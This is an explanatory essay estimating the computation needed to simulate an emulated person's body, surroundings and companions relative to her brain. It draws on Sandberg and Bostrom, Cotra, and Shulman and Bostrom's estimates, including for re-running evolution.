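Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate simulation of the body and environment, which gives the brain enough of the right information to function and act, from a convincing one, which is hard or impossible to tell from the real thing. They thought video-game software could probably provide an adequate environment, even though it covers only sight and sound. An emulated person might find such a world confining, so a convincing one could matter for her long-term well-being.

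A simulated world doesn't have to be accurate to be convincing. In one experiment that Sandberg and Bostrom cite, people accepted changes of 20% in an object's length when they weren't paying direct attention to it, and 3% when they were. A modeller can save a lot of computation by simulating objects less precisely when nobody is paying attention to them.

### The cost of a body

A crude simulated body takes little computation. One model from 2004 had 200 rigid bones, could move in more than 300 independent ways, and ran on an ordinary workstation. Simulating the way real muscles bulge and press on each other takes much more computation.

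To estimate how much computation a convincing body would need, Sandberg and Bostrom started from a 2005 simulation of 30 muscles in the upper limb. It divided the muscles into a million small blocks and took 240 seconds to compute each frame on a processor that performed a few billion operations a second. If "a few" means three, each frame took about 720 billion operations. A whole body has about 600 muscles, or 20 times as many, so each frame would take about 14 trillion operations.

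Sandberg and Bostrom put the total at around a hundred TFLOPS (10¹⁴ FLOPS) but don't state a frame rate. Seven frames a second would give that figure. At the 30 frames a second they use for vision, the total would be about 430 TFLOPS. Their estimate is therefore reasonable but could easily be several times too low.

Body chemistry adds little computation if it is modelled in bulk. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body contains 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of relevant small molecules, whose levels mostly change no faster than once a second. Suppose a program tracked 2,500 kinds in each of a thousand regions of the body, and used a thousand operations a second for each kind in each region. It would need 2.5 billion operations a second, which a phone can perform.

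Sandberg made the same point about hormones in an interview with Gizmodo. Hormones act slowly and fairly simply, so they are easy to simulate compared with a brain, though it is hard to find out what controls their production. He thought an emulation could probably leave out the spleen. Gut bacteria may affect mood, but there are about 10¹⁴ of them, so even one operation per bacterium per second would take as much computation as simulating all the muscles. A modeller would have to simulate what the bacteria release into the blood instead of each bacterium.

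The spinal cord carries messages, but its circuits also learn and help to control standing and walking. If an emulation used a generic spinal cord, the person might spend months of her own time almost paralysed while she learned to use it. Including a copy of her own cord would add almost nothing to the computation, because the human cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every 10,000 in the brain.

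### The cost of the surroundings

Most of the computation needed for a convincing environment goes to vision. Sandberg and Bostrom use an estimate that 518 to 1,037 TFLOPS would be enough to compute realistic lighting 30 times a second by tracing many random light paths through a scene. They suspect this is too high because it covers rendering the whole picture in detail, while the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its view. The program could therefore leave the edges blurred.

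For sound, they cite a method that computes the vibration of all the air in a room. It needs up to 16 TFLOPS for a cube two metres on each side. The computation grows in proportion to the volume, so a living room of 50 cubic metres would need about 100 TFLOPS, and a concert hall of 20,000 cubic metres would need 40,000. In practice a program would follow the paths that sound takes from its source to the listener, which takes much less computation.

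Touch needs more frequent updates than vision, perhaps a thousand a second, because people can feel the fine vibrations made when a finger slides over a surface. Sandberg and Bostrom give no FLOPS figure for it. The program has to compute touch only where the body meets something, which reduces the computation. Balance takes very little computation, and smell and taste should be fairly simple too, although a realistic meal might require a detailed model of the food in the mouth.

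Sandberg and Bostrom put the total for all the senses at several hundred TFLOPS, and adding the body brings it to somewhat less than 10¹⁵ FLOPS. If none of the shortcuts worked, the higher figures for muscles, light and a living room's sound would add up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS. An allowance of 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a convincing body and surroundings is therefore more than their estimate requires, and close to what the higher figures require.

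### A tiny fraction of what?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate a brain by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the operations needed to update each part, and the updates per second. A coarse model might treat the brain as 100 million groups of neurons with 10¹³ connections between them. At one operation per connection and 100 updates a second, it needs 10¹⁵ FLOPS. A model that tracks about a hundred chemicals in each small compartment of every neuron has 10¹⁸ quantities to update. At a thousand operations per quantity and 10,000 updates a second, it needs 10²⁵ FLOPS.

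The table compares their estimates with 10¹⁵ FLOPS for the body and surroundings.

| Level of detail | What the brain model tracks | Brain (FLOPS) | Body and surroundings, relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | About equal |
| Spiking neurons | Each neuron's impulses and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 0.1% |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² | One ten-millionth |
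| Metabolites | Also about 100 chemicals per compartment | 10²⁵ | One ten-billionth |
| Proteins | Also about 1,000 proteins and other chemicals | 10²⁶ | One hundred-billionth |
| Protein complexes | Also their states and locations | 10²⁷ to 10³⁰ | A trillionth to a quadrillionth |
| Single molecules | Every molecule's position and movement | 10⁴³ | 10⁻²⁸ |

The figure for spiking neurons may be too low. Sandberg and Bostrom list 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations and a thousand updates a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. With the higher figure, the body and surroundings would need 0.01% as much computation as the brain.

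"A tiny fraction" is therefore accurate if the brain model has to simulate individual neurons, but not if simulating groups of neurons is enough. In an informal poll, most of the experts at the workshop behind *Whole Brain Emulation* thought an emulation would need a level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolites. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives the corresponding range as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS. Two participants hoped that coarser models would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need to simulate protein complexes.

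Even in the worst of these cases, the extra computation would not delay emulation much. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that rate, doubling the computation would add only one or two years, which is negligible on Chalmers's timescale of centuries.

An AI that isn't a brain emulation may need less computation for its thinking than an emulation would. AI Impacts reports an estimate by Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems with parts of the brain that do similar tasks and concluded that the brain's basic functions might need less than 10¹⁵ FLOPS. A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, explains that this kind of estimate covers the computation needed to do the brain's tasks, not to copy how the brain does them. If Drexler is right, an efficient AI in a convincing simulated world could need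 more computation for the world than for its own thinking.

### If the body needs as much detail as the brain

All the figures so far are for a body simulated in much less detail than the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume that only the brain and some parts of the body are needed to produce accurate behaviour.

If that is wrong and the body needs the same molecular detail as the brain, simulating a whole body would take about 50 times as much computation as simulating its brain. This is simple arithmetic, not a published estimate. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, the brain makes up roughly 2% of a person's weight, and because brain and body are both mostly water, the number of molecules is roughly proportional to weight. The computation needed would rise from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOPS for a model that tracks proteins, and from 10⁴³ to 5 × 10⁴⁴ FLOPS for one that tracks single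 molecules.

Scaling by weight makes sense only for models of this kind. In a model of spiking neurons, the amount of computation depends on the number of synapses, and the liver has hardly any. So the body could need more computation than the brain only in models where the brain already needs an enormous amount. If computers were still improving at the rate of Sandberg and Bostrom's trend, it would take another six to eleven years to make up a factor of 50, so a modeller who could simulate the brain would soon be able to simulate the body too.

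The surroundings could add more computation than the body. The air in a 50-cubic-metre room weighs about 60 kilograms, or some 45 times as much as a brain. With half a tonne of furniture, the room's contents would weigh about 400 times as much as a brain. If they had to be simulated in molecular detail too, most of the computation would go to the furniture.

Someone might demand this much detail for two reasons. One comes from the living-body claim that thinking depends on a body's constant work of keeping itself alive. If so, a model that leaves out the chemistry of the body's cells leaves out part of the thinking. This is a reason to model the molecules of the body, but not those of objects around it, such as a sofa.

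The other reason is that small details might affect everything larger. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "scale separation" for the opposite case, in which a modeller can ignore small-scale details. One can predict a laser's light without following each atom, but one can't ignore the small swirls in a turbulent fluid, because they affect the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation may be infeasible if the brain is like the fluid, in which case the computation needed to simulate a body would hardly matter.

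Even if a simulated brain needs fine detail, its body may not. The body influences the brain only through its nerves, its blood and simple physical effects such as warmth. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and a program can send the right signals along them without simulating every protein in the eye. As one argument for a merely adequate body, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that people keep their memories and personalities when they lose limbs or get artificial cochleas. However, a person's skills fit the length and weight of her limbs, and her hormones affect her temperament. These are good reasons to give her simulated body the right measurements and hormone levels, but that doesn't require a molecular model.

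Accuracy matters more for some of the surroundings. Emulated scientists would learn nothing new about malaria from a merely plausible view through a microscope, and an accurate one would take a huge amount of computation. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for tracking single molecules, simulating one bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram would take about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOPS, several billion times as much as an entire brain of spiking neurons. Coarser models of a cell would need far less, but someone would first have to experiment on real cells to find out what the models could leave out. Heylighen's worry that a simulated world would never be rich enough is therefore reasonable for a laboratory, even though a convincing kitchen would take little computation.

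### Newer hardware and newer worlds

Estimates of the computation needed to emulate a brain have not changed much since 2008, though computers have improved. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and one to three million gigabytes of memory for a human brain, and 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a mouse brain. It considers models ranging from simple spiking neurons to neurons with five compartments each, none of which include hormones, supporting cells or the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories. A complete emulation could therefore need much more computation.

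By their figures, xAI's Colossus computer, with 100,000 H100 chips, could in theory perform over 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. At that theoretical rate, simulating the brain would take 10,000 chips, and simulating the body and surroundings would take one.

In practice, the simulated body and surroundings would need more than one chip, because physics programs usually require more precise arithmetic and rarely use a chip's full capacity. But even 100 chips would add only 1%. Memory is no problem either, since a large modern video game takes up about 100 gigabytes, at most a ten-thousandth of what the brain needs.

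Arithmetic speed is also no longer the main obstacle. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak speed of processors has roughly tripled every two years, while the speed of memory has grown only 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times. This slows a brain model because its neurons constantly send impulses to neurons on other chips. A body exchanges much less data with its brain than the parts of the brain exchange with each other, so simulating one should add little to the data moving between chips.

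More efficient brain software would make the body and surroundings a larger share of the total computation. An ordinary program updates every synapse about 10,000 times a second, although a typical human neuron at rest fires only 0.5 to 4 times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when an impulse arrives, which Zanichelli and colleagues think could reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. If it reduced the brain's computation from 10¹⁹ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS, the body and surroundings would need 1% as much computation as the brain, up from 0.01%. At 10¹⁶ FLOPS, they would need 10% as much.

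Simulating a simple body now takes very little computation. Engineers run physics engines on graphics processors, mostly to train robots. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 four-legged robots at once on a single graphics processor, and in about 20 minutes the robots learned to walk on rough ground. These bodies were made of rigid parts, like the crude human model that ran on a workstation. Simulating soft muscles and skin still takes far more computation.

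Realistic lighting now takes less computation too. Since 2023, some video games have traced paths of light in real time on a home graphics card with less than 100 TFLOPS of ordinary processing power. They trace only a few paths per pixel and use a neural network to clean up the result. The pictures can still be told apart from real life, but Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have been right that 518 TFLOPS was more than vision needed.

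A newer method replaces the physics engine with a neural network trained on video, which can generate each frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. In 2024 Dani Valevski and colleagues imitated the 1993 game *Doom* this way, at about 20 frames a second on one of Google's AI chips. Google chips of about that generation can perform some 200 TFLOPS, judging by a cluster that Zanichelli and colleagues describe. A 1993 home computer ran the original at tens of millions of instructions a second, so the generated version may have used over a million times as much computation. The network's input covered only about the last three seconds of play, so it tended not to preserve anything that had been out of view for longer.

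Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, can generate a much wider range of worlds from a written description. It produces 24 frames a second and keeps a world consistent for a few minutes. The company did not say how much computation this takes.

Generated worlds save people the work of designing each room, but so far they have used more computation than an ordinary program needs to simulate the same surroundings. They also produce mainly pictures, and an emulated person would need to feel a cup and find it in the same cupboard a year later. The most likely arrangement is probably a physics engine that keeps track of the objects, with neural networks filling in their appearance.

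### Running slower or faster

The figures above are for a simulation running in real time, where one simulated second takes one second. Running everything ten times slower requires a tenth as many operations per second, but the same total number, because the computer runs for ten times as long. The ratio of the brain's computation to that of its surroundings also stays the same, provided that both slow down together.

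The largest brain models today run much slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses that ran 65 to 119 times slower on about 14,000 graphics processors. If a similar model ran 100 times slower than real time, along with a simulated body and surroundings, the body and surroundings would need only 10¹³ FLOPS, which a good home graphics card can provide. The emulated person would not notice the slowdown unless she communicated with someone outside the simulation.

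Speed matters more if the emulation has to grow up. Simulating a body and its surroundings for 20 years at 10¹⁵ FLOPS would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, and a brain of spiking neurons would add a thousand times as many. At a hundredth of real time, those 20 years would take 2,000 years to simulate. An emulated infant would therefore have to run at close to real time or faster, whereas a copied adult could be useful at a slower speed.

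Running the simulation faster takes proportionally more computation. At 1,000 times real time, the body and surroundings would need 10¹⁸ FLOPS, as much as a brain of spiking neurons needs in real time. A faster simulation also needs its computers closer together. Sandberg and Bostrom note that signals take at least a millisecond to cross the brain and that light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the computers running a real-time emulation can be no further apart than this. At 1,000 times real time, the limit shrinks to 300 metres.

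This affects Chalmers's imagined being that did as much in a second as the Manhattan Project's scientists did in five years. An emulated scientist who lived through five years in a second would run about 160 million times faster than real time. Simulating the body and surroundings of even one such scientist, without her brain, would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPS, over a thousand times the peak speed of Colossus. If her emulation kept the brain's pattern of signals, the parts of the computer running it would have to fit within about two millimetres of each other. An AI with a different design might avoid that limit.

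### Using a robot instead

Chalmers's other option, a robotic body, needs no environment simulator. The body simulator only has to translate between nerve signals and the robot's motors and sensors. The computer can be outside the robot if the connection between them is fast enough.

However, a robot has to run in real time. A glass knocked off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. An emulation running 65 to 119 times slower than real time would experience the fall as lasting three to six milliseconds, too short to notice the glass moving, let alone catch it. It couldn't keep its balance either. An engineered controller could handle balance while the slow brain chose where to go, much as in the simulated flies, but the brain would then be less fully embodied, because it would mostly be giving the body directions.

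A very fast emulation would have the opposite problem. To an emulation running at 1,000 times real time, the glass would seem to take six and a half minutes to fall, and the robot's hand would seem to take just as long to reach out. The emulation could think quickly between movements, but experiments that depended on the robot's hands would go no faster.

Simulating a body and its surroundings would probably take little computation compared with the brain, so using a robot body instead would save little. The main advantage of a robot body is accuracy, because real surroundings include details as small as bacteria without anyone having to simulate them.

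## How much computation would a simulated society add?

Simulating an emulated woman's furniture adds almost nothing to the computation that her brain needs. Each of her friends might need as much computation as she does, because a faithful model of a person includes a brain. The computation needed for a simulated society therefore depends mostly on how the modeller supplies the people in it.

Suppose simulating one person's brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the figure for spiking neurons, and simulating her body and surroundings takes another 10¹⁵. The table shows how much computation four ways of giving her company would add.

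| Company | Added computation (FLOPS) | Compared with her own brain |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, over a communication link | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| 150 companions run by language models | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.015% |
| 150 emulated companions | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 150 times |
| Eight billion emulated people | 8 × 10²⁷ | Eight billion times |

Emulated companions need a million times as much computation as the same number of language models, so the computation a simulated society would add depends heavily on whether language models are good enough companions.

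### Real people

Real people's brains don't need to be simulated, so the only added computation is for the link, and a phone can already handle a video call. Her friends could also put on headsets and appear in her simulated world. They would bring existing human culture with them, including the results of experiments that nobody could run inside the simulation.

The drawback is that she would have to live at about human pace to talk easily with human friends. At much slower or faster speeds, writing to each other would work better. If her emulation ran 100 times slower than real time, a friend would wait more than eight minutes for a five-second answer. If it ran 1,000 times faster, she would wait nearly three hours for a friend to finish a ten-second sentence.

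### Emulated companions

The figure of 150 comes from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared the brains and group sizes of primates and estimated that a person can maintain about that many stable relationships. Other researchers have found that such data are consistent with a much wider range of estimates. The computation is proportional to the number of companions, so a reader who prefers another figure, such as 500, can substitute it.

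Simulating 150 companions at 10¹⁸ FLOPS each would take 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPS, about one and a half times the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus. Their bodies and surroundings would add only a thousandth of that. On the price trend that Sandberg and Bostrom used, someone who could just afford one emulated brain could afford 151 of them 8 to 14 years later.

Simulating 150 companions may not be enough, because her companions need companions too. If each of them knew 150 people whom nobody else knew, that would add 22,500 people. The next step would add 3.4 million, and the one after that 500 million. Real circles of friends overlap, so the numbers would grow more slowly, but after enough steps the simulation would include most of humanity.

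A modeller could avoid this by creating a closed village in which everyone knows everyone else, but the village might be too small to maintain much of a culture. Joseph Henrich has argued that the few thousand people of Tasmania lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because a small population has fewer experts for others to learn from. Other researchers dispute this. In any case, 151 people could not include a specialist in everything a modern society knows how to do.

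Books would help, and they need storage rather than computation. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens of text, which would take up roughly 60,000 gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one simulated human brain needs one to three million gigabytes. A village could therefore store an enormous library in a small fraction of the memory needed for one villager, although its books would leave out much of the skill that people learn from each other.

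The operators could also save computation by pausing companions when the woman isn't with them. A friend she saw for an hour a week would then need less than 1% of the computation he would need if he ran continuously. But he would have no news for her, because he would have done nothing since they last met.

Emulating everyone alive would take 8 × 10²⁷ FLOPS, or 80 million times the peak of Colossus. If the same trend lasted long enough, this would become affordable 37 to 63 years after the first emulated brain, well within Chalmers's timescale of centuries. One person's development doesn't seem to require emulating everyone, because nobody meets more than a tiny share of humanity. Doing so would matter mainly to someone who agreed with Chollet that intelligence belongs to civilization and wanted to emulate all of it.

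### Companions run by language models

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth. She notes that a simple neural network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters every time it runs. (Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns.) Many large language models use only some of their parameters for each token, and developers call these the active parameters. A model with 50 billion of them that handles 10 tokens a second therefore needs

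2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10 = 10¹² FLOPS

Ten tokens a second is enough for conversation. People speak at about 2.5 words a second, according to Cotra, and an English word is usually one or two tokens, so the companion would have more than half its tokens left for unspoken reasoning.

The estimate leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier parts of a long conversation, and a better companion might use a larger model and think for longer. But even if each companion needed a hundred times as much computation, all 150 would add only 1.5% to the computation for the woman's brain. Convincing bodies and surroundings could take more computation than the companions' minds, adding 15% at 10¹⁵ FLOPS per companion. That is more than necessary, though, because a companion who feels nothing only has to look, sound and move like a person, and only when someone is nearby.

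Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between an adequate simulation and a convincing one is useful here too. Language models can already supply conversation, explanations and a great deal of general knowledge, and in mathematics they could teach her more than 150 average villagers could. They would be worse at some of the other things that friends and neighbours provide:

- **A shared past.** A model with fixed weights would know her mainly through notes about her, and after ten years it might still deal with her much as a well-briefed stranger would.
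- **Practical skill.** Talking about carpentry takes few tokens, but showing her how to plane a board means controlling a pair of hands. This would take more computation, and models are much less good at it.
- **Different points of view.** Companions that all run on one model may have much the same ideas, even if the modeller gives them different names and life stories.
- **New culture.** If the companions mostly repeat what the human record contains, she may be the only one adding to it. It is still unclear how well groups of AI agents accumulate knowledge on their own.

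Whether language models in simulated bodies would be adequate company for an emulated person depends on what she is there to do. A copied adult who spends a month writing software could probably manage with them. An emulated baby needs someone to hold her, notice what she is looking at and answer her first attempts at speech, and nobody knows whether a language model could do this well enough for her to develop normally.

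Simulated companions that need little computation also create a problem for Chalmers's argument. If they could match people in everything people do for each other, they would already count as AI by his definition, and nobody would need to emulate a brain to show that AI is possible. They therefore reduce the computation his emulation needs only if they fall short of people in ways that don't matter to the emulated person.

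A modeller could also combine emulated companions with language models. Five fully emulated friends and 145 language models would add about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, a thirtieth of what 150 emulated companions would need. The five friends would really share the simulated person's life, while the language models would be acquaintances who only needed to be good at small talk.

### When the companions are minds too

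Chalmers compared the resources needed to emulate a brain and its surroundings with those needed for a brain alone. By that comparison, adding 150 emulated companions means the project needs 151 times as much computation. But the project then produces 151 minds, and they serve as one another's society, so each mind doesn't need its own separate set of 150 companions.

With *N* emulated people, the total computation is

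*N* × (*b* + *p*) + *s*

where *b* is the computation for one brain, *p* is what each person needs separately, such as muscles and a view of the world, and *s* is what everyone shares, such as the movement of objects in the village. Dividing by *N* gives the computation per mind:

*b* + *p* + *s*/*N*

As the village grows, the last term shrinks, so the computation per mind falls, but only slightly, because *b* is already nearly all of it. Most of *p* goes to muscles and vision, which must be computed separately for each person because everyone has their own body and viewpoint. The computation per mind therefore stays close to 10¹⁸ FLOPS whether the village has 151 people or eight billion.

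A simulated society would increase the size of the smallest possible project. A company that wanted one emulated programmer, and chose to give her 150 emulated companions, would have to run 151 people. If the companions also did useful work, each worker would need about as much computation as a brain alone. If they were there only for her sake, each hour of her programming would need 151 times as much.

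### Keeping a culture and acquiring one

These figures cover the companions an emulation needs while it runs. Whether it also has to acquire a culture depends on where it comes from. A copied adult already speaks a language and knows how to behave, cook and do her job, provided the scan captured enough detail to preserve what she had learned. Nobody has to write this knowledge down. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that copying a brain should require detailed information about its parts and how they affect each other, but not an understanding of how the whole brain works.

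What an adult has learned from a society may fade without company. The sailor Alexander Selkirk spent more than four years alone on a Pacific island, until a British expedition found him in 1709. Its captain, Woodes Rogers, reported that Selkirk had forgotten so much of his language from lack of use that his rescuers could hardly understand him. Yet he had built huts, chased down goats for food and made clothes from their skins. His case suggests that an adult can keep much of a culture for years without a society, though speech suffers.

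An emulated infant has to acquire everything. If that takes 20 years, which is also Turing's figure for how long a man must spend among others, her brain alone will need

10¹⁸ FLOPS × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is close to the largest published estimates for training an AI model. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, the highest figure it had given for any model at the time. Developers have probably used more since. A large AI company could therefore perform enough operations to simulate an upbringing, although a brain model would use the chips much less efficiently than a language model does. If the brain model needs more detail than spiking neurons, an upbringing would require far more computation than such a company could perform. At 10²² FLOPS, it would take ten thousand times as much.

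Cotra made a similar calculation with a longer childhood and a brain that needs much less computation. She assumed 10¹⁵ FLOPS for a model that does the brain's work without copying its parts, and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She doubted that this would be enough to train transformative AI, partly because existing models learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also start with useful expectations from evolution, such as what a face looks like. She therefore centred her estimate for this approach on about a thousand times as much computation. An accurately emulated infant would not need that correction, because it would start with a baby's brain and learn as fast as a baby does.

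Someone also has to bring her up. Real parents would add no computation but would tie her to real time, so her childhood would take 20 years. If 150 emulated adults came with her, they would need about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP over the same period, though they would also be living their own lives. Once she had grown up, the operators could copy her as easily as a scanned adult, so a thousand copies would need only one childhood. But a society of her copies would have little variety, and a more varied one would need an upbringing or a scan for each different person.

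### Starting without a culture

If a modeller chose to start with emulated children who had no adults or books to learn from, the children would have to invent their own language, tools and institutions over many generations. A rough upper limit on the computation this might take is the amount needed to emulate everyone who has ever lived.

Bostrom gave an estimate in 2003, in the article in which he argued that we may be living in a computer simulation. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain. He put the result at 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, but his own numbers multiply to

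10¹¹ × 50 × (3 × 10⁷) × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷) = 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷

so his answer is about 15 times too low. The mistake makes little difference to his argument, since he was imagining a computer the size of a planet that could perform 10⁴² operations a second. At the 10¹⁸ FLOPS assumed for the woman's brain, the total would be 1.5 × 10³⁸ FLOP, or some 240 billion upbringings.

Bostrom's total covers brains only. He accepted that simulating the environment would add to it but thought that brains would need most of the computation. The simulation could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked. If anyone noticed a mistake, the operators could edit that person's brain. Whether brains would need most of the computation depends on which end of his range for a brain is right. If each person's body and surroundings need 10¹⁵ FLOPS to be convincing,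 they add only 1% to a brain of 10¹⁷ FLOPS but need ten times as much computation as a brain of 10¹⁴ FLOPS.

Filling in details on demand also works better for preserving an illusion than for developing a culture. A society that studied made-up details could still produce languages, laws and mathematics, but it would be much less likely to produce a working vaccine.

### Evolving the brains as well

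The most demanding way to create a simulated society would be to evolve the capacity for culture too. Chalmers's reply does not require this, because a copied human brain already has that capacity. But his second argument for AI was that evolution produced intelligence, and several writers have tried to estimate how much computation repeating evolution would take.

Cotra started with the number of nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals with similarly simple nervous systems had been alive at any time, that each one's nervous system performed about 10,000 FLOPS, and that about 10¹⁶ seconds had passed since the first neurons:

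10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

She presented this as one of several possible biological anchors, or reference points, for the computation needed to train transformative AI, and said she had spent the least time on it. The essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls her anchors "intuitively compelling guesses".

The estimate includes nothing for bodies or surroundings. Cotra says in the same report that she expects an environment to take much less computation to run than the AI that learns in it. That is reasonable for an AI with a large model, but it can't be right for realistic worms. BAAIWorm's simulated body has 96 muscles, and updating each one a thousand times a second, with one operation per update, would take about 10⁵ FLOPS. That is ten times what Cotra allows for the whole nervous system, and simulating realistic physics would take far more. If each worm's body and patch of soil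 needed a billion FLOPS, which is modest by the standards of computer games, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP.

Brains take nearly all the computation in a simulation of human beings, but in a simulation of worms the surroundings do. Other animals add nothing to Cotra's estimate, because it already includes every nervous system alive at the time. Bostrom's estimate likewise already includes the people in his simulated history.

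In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined Chalmers's evolutionary argument. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons. They estimated that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS to run a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were.

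The lower figure seems to be a mistake. Their least demanding neuron model needs about 1 FLOPS per neuron, so running 10²⁵ neurons a billion times faster than real time would take 10³⁴ FLOPS. That figure better fits their conclusion that a century of progress would not be enough. The fastest computer of the day could perform 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and they expected tenfold growth about every 6.7 years, so computers would reach about 10³¹ FLOPS after a century, which would just meet the lower figure as printed.

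Their figures are also rates, whereas Cotra's is a total. Over a year, the corrected range comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Cotra's estimate is just below that range, which is reasonable for a calculation based on very simple neurons.

Shulman and Bostrom also left out bodies and surroundings, but they said so and considered whether it mattered. If intelligence could evolve only in a world much like our ancestors', and that world had to be simulated down to its smallest physical details, the task would be hopeless. They thought it more plausible that an artificial environment would work better than a copy of nature, because its designers could reward reasoning directly. Much natural selection has little to do with intelligence, as when parasites and immune systems evolve against each other. Leaving out such selection might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude,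 and they saw no good way to tell which.

The computation required could also be far greater than the history of life on Earth suggests. If evolution produces human-level intelligence on only a tiny share of planets, everyone who wonders about it will still live on one of them, so our existence doesn't show that one simulated Earth would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom find some reassurance in octopuses and crows, which evolved their impressive cleverness separately from us. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. But no other species has reached human-level intelligence or developed anything like human cumulative culture, so the last steps might still have needed a lot of luck.

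Robots would need no simulated environment, but they would have to survive and reproduce in the wild at real-world speed. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important steps in evolution this way might take millions of years.
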